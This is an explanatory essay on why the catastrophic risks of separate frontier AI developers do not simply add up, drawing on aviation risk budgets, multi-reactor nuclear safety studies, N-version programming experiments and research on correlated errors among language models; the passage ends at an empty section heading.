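# Why the catastrophic risks of separate AI developers do not add up: shared causes and competition

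## When separate risks add up and when they do not

A risk budget is the total risk that a regulator or company will tolerate, divided among the sources of danger. Each source's portion is its risk share. Engineers adopted the method because a complicated machine can fail in more ways than anyone can check at once. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and to the developers, the companies and laboratories that train these models.

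Definitions of catastrophe vary, and the choice of definition affects how the risks from separate developers add up. Two American state laws on frontier AI, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold at a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Some writers instead mean human extinction.

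Civil aviation has a well-documented risk budget. In the 1960s, while working on the certification of Concorde, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's own systems. All system failures together were therefore allowed to cause one severe accident per ten million flight hours. Checking every hazard against a collective limit was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred system failures that could destroy it, and allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The figure still appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the FAA, the U.S. aviation regulator. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a smaller example from rocket launches. U.S. rules once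 set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to the sum of the earlier limits.

In AI, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to allocate across capabilities, so a developer that wants better coding models might assign more of it to cyberattack risk. *CENTRY* (2026) writes an AI system's total risk budget as a sum, $B = B^{(D)} + B^{(H)} + B^{(M)}$, with shares for datasets, hardware and models. Both divide the budget within one organisation or system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that current practice falls short of even this, because developers' safety frameworks mostly judge one risk at a time and often contain no criteria for the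 aggregate.

Suppose that a society tolerates a 5% chance of catastrophe per year, which is far too high but makes the arithmetic easy, and allots 1% to each of five developers. A developer that keeps to its share guarantees only that its own systems have at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that year. The scheme is attractive because no developer needs to know what happens inside its rivals, and adding the shares should give the total risk.

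Addition can mislead here in four ways:

1. Failures can overlap, so that the sum is higher than the real chance that anyone fails.
2. The sum gives no information about the chance that several developers fail together.
3. One developer's conduct can change the risk that another developer runs.
4. The estimates behind all the shares can be wrong in the same direction.

Overlap is an error on the safe side. The other three can leave a budget looking sound when it is not.

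### The exact rule

Probabilities add exactly only when the failures exclude one another, so that no two can happen together. The general formula for two events appears in many textbooks, among them one for nuclear engineers by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*:

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

The last term removes the cases that the sum counts twice. When a die is rolled, the chance of a two is 1/6 and the chance of an even number is 1/2, which add up to 2/3. But a two is an even number, so the chance of getting one or the other is only 1/2.

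Since the last term is never negative, the sum is never too low. The same goes for any number of events, whatever the dependence among them:

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_n) \le P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \dots + P(A_n)$$

This is Boole's inequality. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) uses it to bound a joint risk by adding up separate ones, and describes the result as easy to get but conservative. If the shares of a risk budget sum to 5%, and every developer's true probability of failure stays within its share, then the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed 5%. However, this guarantee covers only a fixed set of probabilities, so it may not hold if they change.

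Independence does not make the probabilities of separate failures add up, although people sometimes say it does. Two failures are independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other, and the chance of both is then the product of the two probabilities. Because independent failures can both happen, the sum of their probabilities is slightly higher than the chance that at least one happens. The sum is still an upper limit on that chance, and Boole's inequality shows that this is true whether or not the failures are independent.

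If failures are independent and rare, the sum of their probabilities is close to the chance of at least one failure. Vesely and colleagues put the error of simple addition at about ten percent or less when each event has a probability below 0.1, but the error can be larger with more than two or three events. For example, five independent failures at 10% each sum to 50%, while the chance of at least one is 41%. The size of the sum is a better guide to the error. At a sum of 5%, the overshoot is a tenth of a percentage point, and at aviation's one in ten million it is negligible.

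The mistaken claim is partly true. *On competing risk and degradation processes* explains that independent risks add exactly when measured by accumulated hazard rate, but dependent risks may not. The hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A yearly probability of 1% corresponds to an accumulated hazard of 0.01005. Five such independent risks have a total accumulated hazard of 0.05025, which corresponds to a yearly probability of 4.90%.

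Expected losses are easier to add. An expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Expected losses can be added exactly, however the risks are related, as long as the total loss is the sum of the separate losses. That condition can fail. *A Public-Private Insurance Model for Natural Risk Management* (2020), which studies earthquake and flood insurance for Italian homes, notes that the combined expected loss is greater than the sum if the two disasters together damage a house more than they would separately, but it leaves open whether they do.

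*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes expected harm as the basic quantity for judging the misuse of AI. One advantage of expected harm is that it is easy to add across developers. Limits such as "more than 50 people" killed are harder to combine. If two developers' systems cause 30 deaths each, neither developer has crossed the limit alone, although 60 people are dead. Boole's inequality bounds the chance that at least one developer crosses the limit, but not the chance that their combined harm does.

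### Five developers at 1% each

The five developers again each have a true 1% chance of catastrophe in a given year, and only the correlation between their failures varies.

| How the failures relate | At least one failure | Two or more | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude one another | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 4.90% | 0.098% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Uncertain technology | 4.1% | 0.81% | 1 in a million |
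| Fully dependent | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100 |

If the five developers' risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^5$. Subtracting the chance of exactly one failure, $5 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^4$, gives the chance of two or more. Under "uncertain technology", all five developers build on the same technology, which has a 10% chance of being unsound. If it is unsound, each developer independently runs a 10% risk of failure that year. If it is sound, none of them runs any risk. Each developer's overall risk is therefore still 10% of 10%, or 1%, and the chance of at least one failure is $0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^5)$. Under full dependence, a single flaw either causes all five to fail or never appears.

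Every developer in every row has kept to its share, so checking the shares alone would not distinguish the rows. With the individual probabilities fixed, dependence that makes failures cluster lowers the chance of at least one failure and raises the chance of several at once. The average number of failures is 0.05 a year in each row, and it equals the chance of at least one failure, plus the chance of at least two, and so on up to five. If the chance of at least one failure falls, at least one of the other probabilities in that sum must rise.

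Uncertain technology and full dependence are both examples of a common cause, one underlying fault or event that can make several sources fail. A common cause produces correlated failures, which occur together more often than independence would predict, even if no developer influences another. In the uncertain-technology case, a catastrophe at one developer would show that the technology is unsound and that each of the other four had also been running a 10% risk. A year in which nobody fails is much weaker evidence, and lowers the probability that the technology is unsound from 10% to about 6%.

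Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem at sites with several reactors. Analysts often just added up the risks of the individual reactors, but the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, considers this simplification limited in several ways. The Finnish research centre VTT lists separate risk measures for accidents at exactly one reactor, at one or more, and at two or more.

Which measure matters for AI depends on the catastrophe. If a single failure would end human civilisation, only the chance of at least one failure matters, because a second would change nothing. Common causes then reduce the risk. If five developers each have a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1% when they can only fail together, compared with nearly 5% when they fail independently. Correlation is a worry in itself only if people could survive a first failure.

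Suppose they could. Recovery may then rely on the other developers' being sound. Their models could help to trace and repair the damage, say, or take over work that people had entrusted to the failed system. If society can cope with one failed developer but not with two, the figures to compare are 0.098% for independent failures and 0.81% for uncertain technology, an eightfold difference with identical shares. This is the logic of redundancy in engineering. Vesely and colleagues give the example of three sensors where the system fails once two of them do. For $n$ independent parts that each fail with probability $p$, the chance that $m$ or more fail is

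$$\sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

and the formula is no use once the parts share a cause.

Simultaneous failures also matter if harm grows faster than the number of failures. If harm grows with the square of that number, for example, two failures do four times the damage of one. Expected harm per year, measured in units of the harm from a single failure, is then 0.052 with independent failures, 0.07 under uncertain technology and 0.25 under full dependence. Adding up the shares gives 0.05 in all three cases.

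In the aviation budget, engineers rely on independence when they multiply the failure rates of redundant parts to show that a particular failure stays within its share of one in a billion. They do not need it to add the hundred shares together. Suppose that an aircraft is lost only if two control channels fail together, and that each fails three times in 100,000 flight hours. If the channels are independent, the joint rate is 0.9 in a billion, just inside the share. If one failure in a hundred instead comes from something that disables both channels (reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor), the joint rate is at least 300 in a billion, which is three hundred times the share and three times the budget for all hundred failures combined. The FAA guidance warns that the independence engineers assume "may not exist in the practical sense" and calls for separate studies of equipment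 installed close together, of outside events such as fire or bird strikes, and of shared errors in design, manufacture and maintenance. It also does not accept the numbers alone as sufficient. Under the British rules behind the budget, no single failure could be allowed to destroy the aircraft, however improbable it was.

### When one developer changes another's risk

Unlike a common cause, interaction changes a developer's own probability of catastrophe. Interaction here means that one source's actions change another source's risk. The *Fault Tree Handbook* gives the example of a resistor that overheats and makes a nearby transistor more likely to fail. Among AI developers, the most likely form of interaction is competition, in which a rival's progress leads a developer to release sooner or test less.

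Suppose that four developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a sum of 4%. A fifth enters the market, also at 1%, and the added competition raises the risk of each of the other four to 1.5%. The sum is now 7%, an increase of three percentage points, only one of which is the entrant's own risk. Correcting for cases in which more than one developer fails makes little difference. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 3.94% to 6.81%.

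This can happen even if the entrant never has an accident. In its work on reactor sites, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term "propagating" for the physical counterpart, a sequence that starts at one unit, does no core damage there, and causes core damage at another. With AI developers, no malfunction is needed, and a product launch might be enough.

The 1.5% is an assumption, and an entrant could instead lower the total risk. If it published a good safety method that brought the other four developers down to 0.7% each, the total would fall from 4% to 3.8%, including the entrant's own 1%. Arithmetic cannot show whether rivalry makes developers more or less dangerous, because that depends on how they behave.

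In the example, the four established developers exceed their shares, so a regulator could keep the total at 5% by holding each of them to 1%. If every developer keeps its actual risk within its share whatever its rivals do, Boole's inequality still limits the total to 5%. But this is a much stronger commitment than the one the scheme began with. Each developer has to re-estimate its risk whenever a rival changes its conduct, and has to hold back when it has the most to lose by doing so. A developer that calculated its 1% last year, taking its competitors' conduct as given, has not made this commitment.

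Nor is it settled what the estimate should include. Koessler and colleagues point out that for many AI risks it is unclear whether a developer should count the systems it expects from competitors. If it did, they warn, each company could end up behaving recklessly partly because it expects the others to. (The issue comes up when companies measure marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a world in which rivals' systems already exist.)

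Attributing all three points to the entrant counts two of them twice, because they are already included in the other four developers' shares. Three for the entrant and 1.5 for each of the others add up to nine, but the total is seven. A regulator can hold developers responsible for their effects on one another, and may have good reasons to, but the amounts attributed to each developer will then no longer add up to the total.

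### Shares that are wrong together

All of this assumes that the 1% figure is true, but nobody can observe the actual risk. In practice, a developer's share limits only its estimated risk. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of frontier AI risk highly unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from, so the estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgment, and because a company that faces a limit has a motive to produce an estimate below it.

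If the errors in developers' estimates were unrelated, some would be high and some low, and across many developers they would partly cancel. But the errors may be related. Ziosi and colleagues observe that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous external evaluations, and they worry about what this means for the independence and diversity of oversight. When several developers rely on the same evaluator or test, all their estimates leave out whatever it misses.

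Suppose each of the five developers reports a 1% risk, and any estimation method has a one-in-five chance of giving a figure three times too low. If the developers use five different methods that err independently, the true sum of their risks has about a 6% chance of exceeding 10% and about a 0.03% chance of reaching 15%. If all five use the same method, the sum has a 20% chance of reaching 15%. The average sum is 7% in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at averages would miss this difference.

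The usual precaution is a safety margin, which European guidance asks developers to include, though Ziosi and colleagues report that they often leave it out. If developers' methods err independently, a modest margin on each developer's share of the risk does much to protect the total, because many of the methods are unlikely to be badly wrong at once. A shared method needs a larger margin because its errors affect every developer's estimate. To keep the total at 5% even if the shared method's estimates are three times too low, every developer would have to aim for a third of a percent.

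## Several reactors on one site

Nearly 80% of the world's nuclear power sites have more than one reactor, an IAEA safety officer said at a U.S. regulatory conference in 2026. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the officer complained that in safety assessment "we still have one reactor at the time mindset". But engineers have been calculating the risk of accidents involving several reactors on one site since the early 1980s, and such an accident happened in 2011.

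### How "plant" came to mean one reactor

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, work out which further failures would have to follow, and add up the frequencies of the sequences that would lead to an accident. The most common result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's fuel. Analysts usually calculate it for a single reactor. Fleming recalls in *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* that at some sites with two similar units, analysts assessed only one and relied on symmetry for the other.

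Regulators have given some attention to the combined risk from several reactors. *Multi-unit risk assessment of nuclear power plants* (Yang, 2018) points out that the first big American risk study, in 1975, compared the total risk from 100 reactors with other man-made risks. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) restricts the sharing of safety systems between units. If reactors are so interconnected that an accident at one could endanger another, its siting rules require planners to assume that all of them release radioactivity at once. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC considered going further but dropped the issue.

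In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals. Reactor accidents at "a nuclear power plant" should add no more than 0.1% to nearby people's existing risk of accidental death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. But "plant" can mean one reactor or a whole facility. Fleming observes that the owners of several two-unit facilities used the word for the facility, while the NRC's staff generally used it for a single unit. In 2005 the staff defended this practice on the grounds that no site had more than three reactors and that each posed a low risk, but they conceded that the 1986 policy used both "plant" and "site" and that nobody could be sure what its drafters had intended. A year earlier, the NRC's own advisory committee had instead held that the combined risk from all the reactors on a site should stay within the health goals.

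The people living around a site are exposed to every reactor on it. If the goals apply to each unit, three reactors can each comply and together impose three times the tolerated risk on the same neighbours. At Kori in South Korea, which has eight units, applying the goals this way would allow eight times the risk.

Fleming also objects to the evidence behind the staff's position. The assessments that showed low risk assumed that only one core could be damaged at a time, so they could not show that joint accidents were rare.

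### The Seabrook study

An early assessment of Seabrook in New Hampshire, where the owners then planned two reactors, did not make that assumption. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) dates the assessment to December 1983. The analysts first assessed one unit and then built a simpler model of both.

The estimated core damage frequency for a single reactor was 2.3 in 10,000 per year. Doubling this gives 4.6 in 10,000 for the site, only about 7% more than the two-unit model's figure of 4.3 in 10,000 for damage to at least one core. But that 4.3 included 0.32 in 10,000 for accidents that damaged both cores. If the reactors had failed independently, the frequency of damage to both would have been about 5 in 100 million, some 600 times lower.

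Fleming writes that nobody had expected this, because the two units shared so little. Each had its own emergency diesel generators and cooling-water pumps, and they stood about 500 feet apart. They mainly shared the connection to the electricity grid and the tunnels that brought in cooling water. Earthquakes accounted for 88% of the joint frequency.

That percentage depends on the crude assumption that an earthquake strong enough to break a component at one unit would break every similar component at both. Yang reports that the analysts' uncertainty range for the joint frequency ran from about 1 in a million to 120 in a million per year. Fleming suggests taking the numbers "with a grain of salt", but still thinks the joint frequency is too high to dismiss. The figures support that view, because even without earthquakes the joint frequency is 4.5 in a million per year, about 85 times the figure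 for independent reactors.

The study also compared the harm from one release with that from two. In one severe scenario, a double release made at least one early death from radiation roughly five times as likely. Many people would receive a dose just below the lethal threshold from one reactor, and a second release would push them over it. Later cancer deaths only about doubled, because the model had no threshold for them. By contrast, Stutzke (2014), in *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Accident Risk*, mentions informal NRC calculations in which harm to health grew less than in proportion to the release. Neither result settles whether two releases do more than twice the harm of one, because both depend on the release size and weather that the analysts assumed.

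The owners cancelled the second reactor, and later updates of the assessment covered only the first.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi site in Japan. The reactors that were running shut down safely and their emergency generators started, as designed. Then the tsunami arrived and left several units without power, and the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. According to Yang, this was the first time severe accidents had happened simultaneously at several reactors on one site.

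The earthquake and the tsunami that followed it were the common cause of three reactors losing power, so no reactor had to damage another. Units 5 and 6 survived because they stood on higher ground, so sharing a site and a company with the others was not enough to make a reactor fail.

The accidents at the units also made each other worse. A hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 stopped the work to restore power at Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 exploded at Unit 4, where no core had melted. The site had no plan for managing accidents at several units at once. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* (2021) adds that simultaneous accidents can overstretch shared systems and emergency crews. According to Fleming, single-unit assessments typically assume that equipment can be borrowed from the neighbouring reactor but almost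 always ignore the chance that that reactor will need it too.

Nobody can say how much of the damage came from interaction between the reactors. Unit 2 might have melted down even if Unit 1 had never exploded, and with only one accident, there is no case without the explosion to compare it with.

### The beta factor

The simplest way to put a number on a common cause is the beta factor, as in the example of the aircraft's control channels. If a component fails at rate $\lambda$, and causes that it shares with similar components produce failures at rate $\lambda_c$, then

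$$\beta = \frac{\lambda_c}{\lambda}$$

Suppose that each of two reactors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year. If they are independent, the chance that both are damaged in the same year is the square of that, or 1 in 10 billion. Now let $\beta$ be 0.1, so that a tenth of each reactor's risk comes from causes that damage both. The joint probability is approximately

$$\beta\lambda + \big((1-\beta)\lambda\big)^2 = 10^{-6} + 0.81 \times 10^{-10}$$

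which is about 1 in a million, ten thousand times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the first term.

The beta factor also affects how much a safety improvement helps. If engineers make each of two reactors ten times safer, joint damage becomes a hundred times rarer if the reactors are independent, but only ten times rarer if the beta factor stays constant. To do better, they have to reduce the shared causes specifically.

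A single beta factor is too crude for more than two components, because it assumes that every shared cause disables all of them. The Seabrook analysts faced this problem with the emergency diesel generators, two at each reactor. Of the eight relevant common-cause events in their data, they judged that seven would disable both generators at one reactor and only one would disable all four. A single beta factor would have treated all eight as threats to both reactors. Separating the events was an improvement, but it left the estimate of the link between the reactors dependent on a judgment about one event.

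Korean researchers found a similar spread when they modelled a loss of grid power at all six reactors on a site. Yang reports that 92% of the resulting core damage accidents involved one reactor, 7% involved two and fewer than 1% involved three or more. Earthquakes damaged more reactors per accident, an average of 1.66 in a 2007 calculation for a hypothetical five-reactor site.

### Calculating the risk of a site

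Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) give the fullest American example of multi-unit analysis in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*. They studied an unnamed site with two nearly identical reactors, as it stood in 2012.

The analysts first sorted the initiating events, the disturbances that can start an accident. An event counted as site-wide if it would force both reactors to shut down, immediately or eventually. Earthquakes, high winds, loss of grid power, loss of cooling water and certain fires counted, but a ruptured steam generator tube did not. Some events affect both reactors only some of the time. About half of the grid failures that cut power to one reactor also cut it to the other, compared with 6% of power losses that begin inside the plant.

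Next, the team looked for anything the reactors had in common. The two units shared the switchyards, a backup source of power, some emergency water supplies and portable pumps, and several of their buildings were connected. The team also looked for identical parts, because two pumps of the same design can fail from the same defect even if no pipe or wire connects them. The staff of both units had the same training and procedures, which could spread a mistake but could also help them respond.

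The third step was to assign coupling factors. A coupling factor is the probability that the second reactor suffers a particular failure, given that the first one has. Cooper and Kuritzky list 0.2 for most common-cause equipment failures and 1 for failures in the largest groups of similar cooling-water parts. The team also assigned 1 to much of the earthquake damage. They chose these values by judgment, and deliberately set them high, because the records contain too few failures to estimate them.

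Finally, the team calculated how often both reactors would be damaged. A single-unit assessment already lists the combinations of failures that are just enough to damage a core, such as a loss of grid power together with a fault that keeps both emergency generators from taking up the load. For each combination, the frequency of joint damage is

$$F_{\text{both}} = F_{\text{one}} \times \frac{f_{\text{both}}}{f_{\text{one}}} \times (c + q - cq)$$

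Here $F_{\text{one}}$ is how often the combination damages one reactor, and the fraction is the share of initiating events that reach both. The coupling factor is $c$, and $q$ is the chance that a reactor suffers core damage after such an event for any reason. The bracket is the chance that the second reactor is also damaged, through the shared failure or separately.

Suppose that after grid failures a certain combination damages one reactor once in 100,000 years. Half of the grid failures reach both units, $c$ is 0.2 and, on the project's figures, $q$ is about 0.0015. Both reactors would then be damaged about once in a million years. If $c$ were zero, this would happen 7.5 times in a billion years. The analysts repeated this calculation for the combinations that made up about 95% of the single-unit damage frequency and scaled up the result to cover the rest.

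Stutzke offers a rougher method that needs only a single-unit assessment. For $n$ identical reactors, the expected harm from the whole site satisfies

$$R_{\text{site}} \le n R_{\text{site-wide}} + n^2 R_{\text{single}}$$

where the two terms on the right are one reactor's risk from site-wide events and from events that begin at one unit. The first term is a plain sum because Stutzke assumes that harm is proportional to the number of damaged reactors. The square allows for accidents that spread: an event can begin at any of the $n$ reactors and might reach all of them. The bound is close to the true figure if site-wide events dominate, but for five reactors it multiplies the risk from single-unit events by 25.

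### What the NRC's study found

The table groups the hazards and gives core damage frequencies per million years of reactor operation. The ratios are calculated from the frequencies that Cooper and colleagues list.

| Hazard | One particular reactor | Both reactors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 52 | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| Loss of grid or switchyard power | 40 | 1.8 | 5% |
| High wind | 14 | 0.8 | 6% |
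| Earthquake | 11 | 6.9 | 63% |
| Loss of cooling water | 9 | 3.2 | 37% |
| Total | 125 | 13 | 10% |

(The study's text puts the ratio for wind below 1%, but its frequencies give 6%.) The overall ratio corresponds to the beta factor of 0.1 in the earlier example. It would be somewhat lower if the total for one reactor included accidents that cannot involve the other reactor.

Adding the two reactors' damage frequencies gives 250 per million years, while the frequency of damage to at least one is 237. As at Seabrook, the sum is only a little too high. The difference, 13 per million years, is the study's frequency of damage to both reactors, which is more than 800 times the roughly 0.016 per million years expected if they were independent.

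The figures for one reactor are a poor guide to which hazards threaten both. Fire is the largest contributor to the single-unit frequency but contributes only about 2% of the joint frequency. Earthquakes contribute 9% of the single-unit frequency and 53% of the joint frequency. The ratio of joint to single-unit frequency also depends on the earthquake's strength. It is 6% in the weakest class and 100% in the strongest, so an average of 10% describes hardly any of the actual hazards.

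A shared event explains only part of the dependence. If both reactors lost power together but all later failures were independent, joint damage would be 35 to 140 times rarer than the study estimates, depending on the type of power loss. Most of the risk in these cases comes from identical equipment that fails in the same way at both reactors.

Cooper and colleagues also tested newer pump seals and the portable emergency equipment that the U.S. industry adopted after Fukushima. Together, these measures roughly halve the joint frequency. They cut the contribution from loss of cooling water by 94%, but make little or no difference in the strongest earthquakes, which wreck the structures. Earthquakes account for more than four fifths of the remaining joint risk.

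These frequencies are all modelled, and the team expects them to be too high because the coupling factors are cautious. The calculation also becomes unwieldy so quickly that the team could analyse only two scenarios for joint releases of radioactivity, as opposed to core damage. It warns that its method may not be practical for more than two reactors.

### What regulators changed and what they left alone

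After Fukushima, Canada became the first country to require operators to assess multi-unit risk. In 2019 the IAEA published a method that it describes as the first attempt to extend the existing single-unit process to several units.

The United States moved more slowly. The NRC was already considering whether to treat multi-unit core damage as a general safety issue when the accident happened. Yang reports that its screening panel then recommended closing the case because a conservative estimate put the risk low and better tools would take years to develop. Most American sites have no more than two reactors, and fewer people live around them than around Korean or many European sites. The tools now partly exist. The NRC ended its Level 3 risk assessment project with a draft summary in May 2026 (*Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)*, 2026). But it says it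 will not base any decision about the site studied on these results alone, and an American technical standard for multi-unit assessment is still in preparation.

Many other standards still apply to each reactor separately. At the 2026 conference, Rocky Summit of the engineering firm Enercon said that U.S. guidance largely treats the units on a site in "silos". He asked how anyone would notice the buildup if two or four reactors each released a little radioactivity but stayed below the limit for a single reactor. The IAEA's 1999 safety objectives are also set per reactor. They call for core damage less than once in 10,000 years at existing reactors and less than once in 100,000 years at new ones. The stricter target limits how much each new reactor adds to the total risk, but it does not address whether the new reactor would fail together with the old ones.

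### What the method needs and AI lacks

The NRC's analysts could list what two reactors share because the layout was fixed and the owner had volunteered the information. Outsiders cannot do the same for AI developers, who keep much of their training data and many of their methods secret. What the developers have in common also changes with each new model, whereas the NRC could learn something useful about a site by studying it as it had stood more than a decade earlier, in 2012.

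A reactor site usually has one operator. If an assessment shows that a single defect could disable the pumps at two reactors, the operator can replace one set with a different design, and it benefits from the lower risk. Rival AI developers have no common management to decide which of them should use a different method or bear the cost.

Having a single operator also makes interaction easier to model. One reactor can endanger another through physical events such as an explosion or a spreading fire, or by using up shared equipment and staff, and engineers can trace these routes on a plan of the site. A coupling factor describes how a failure at one reactor affects another, so it doesn't account for a developer that takes more risk because its rival has succeeded.

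Failure records are scarce even for reactors. The industry database that the conference panel discussed holds only about 100 events, and the panel warned against extrapolating from them to failures of five, six or seven components at once. No record exists of catastrophes caused by AI developers, so any coupling factor would be a guess. A better estimate would require evidence of how AI systems fail, and their ordinary mistakes are the most plentiful evidence. Researchers can count how often two models make the same mistakes, though these everyday errors may have little to do with the failures that would cause a catastrophe.

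## Models from different companies that make the same mistakes

Engineers who need a very reliable program sometimes use N-version programming, an idea from 1978 in which separate teams write N programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the majority decides the output. If three programs fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, the majority will be wrong on only about three inputs in a million. The Airbus A310 used a variant with two programs to control its slats and flaps. Interest has revived now that language models can write programs cheaply, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

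The arithmetic assumes that programs written separately also fail separately. People often assume the same about AI models from different companies.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a program that had already passed several million tests.

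Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

To see what independence would predict, let $P_0$ be the chance that no program fails on an input and $P_1$ the chance that exactly one does, both calculated from the programs' individual failure rates. The chance that two or more fail is then

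$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

With the observed rates, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million, a tenth of the actual number. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Because the failures clustered, at least one program failed on only about 16,500 inputs, compared with the roughly 18,800 that independence would predict.

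One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. The joint failures therefore didn't come from students at the same university copying one another's habits either.

Four programmers made the same subtle mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in borderline cases. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer checked only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry. People who have never met can have the same gaps if they learned from similar courses.

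About half of the 45 faults they found occurred in more than one program. Another explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Compilers and tests may also catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so that the faults left in a finished program are mostly the shared ones.

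Programs that share a fault do not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine error made each of the four affected programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times.

The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the people who wrote them had worked as programmers for less than a year. Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether the versions' failures were statistically independent. They had claimed that the gain from using several versions may be smaller than multiplying the failure rates suggests, not that several versions are useless.

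### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) looked for shared mistakes in three sets of AI answers. Two sets came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, history and computer science. The Helm leaderboard had 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and the HuggingFace leaderboard had 349 models, all with openly available weights, answering 12,032. For the third set, the team asked 20 models from five companies to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

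Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Counting agreement on all questions would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60%. Most HuggingFace questions have ten options, which lowers the random figure to 12.7%, but the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random.

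On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

The team ran a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. A regression estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. The table gives the estimated increase in agreement on wrong answers, in percentage points. The last row is the sum of the regression's accuracy terms.

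| Characteristic of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture (network design) | 7.6 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.6 |

Models of similar size also agreed more. But the accuracy result matters most for rival developers, because it holds even when the models come from different companies and have different architectures. On Helm, the effect of accuracy on how often two models made the same errors was about six times the effect of coming from the same company. A risk budget would cover the developers with the most capable models, so independence would be most useful among those models, but it seems to be weakest there.

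Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of 0 means the two models agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike older versions of this measure, theirs counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option. They found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

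Similar errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work, because a checker that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model's true score was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%.

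Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This share corresponds to the chance that all five developers fail in the earlier example, and it shows how much correlation can matter when many decisions have to go wrong together. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, though, in which case the firms were right to agree on rejecting them.

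### Forecasts from three companies

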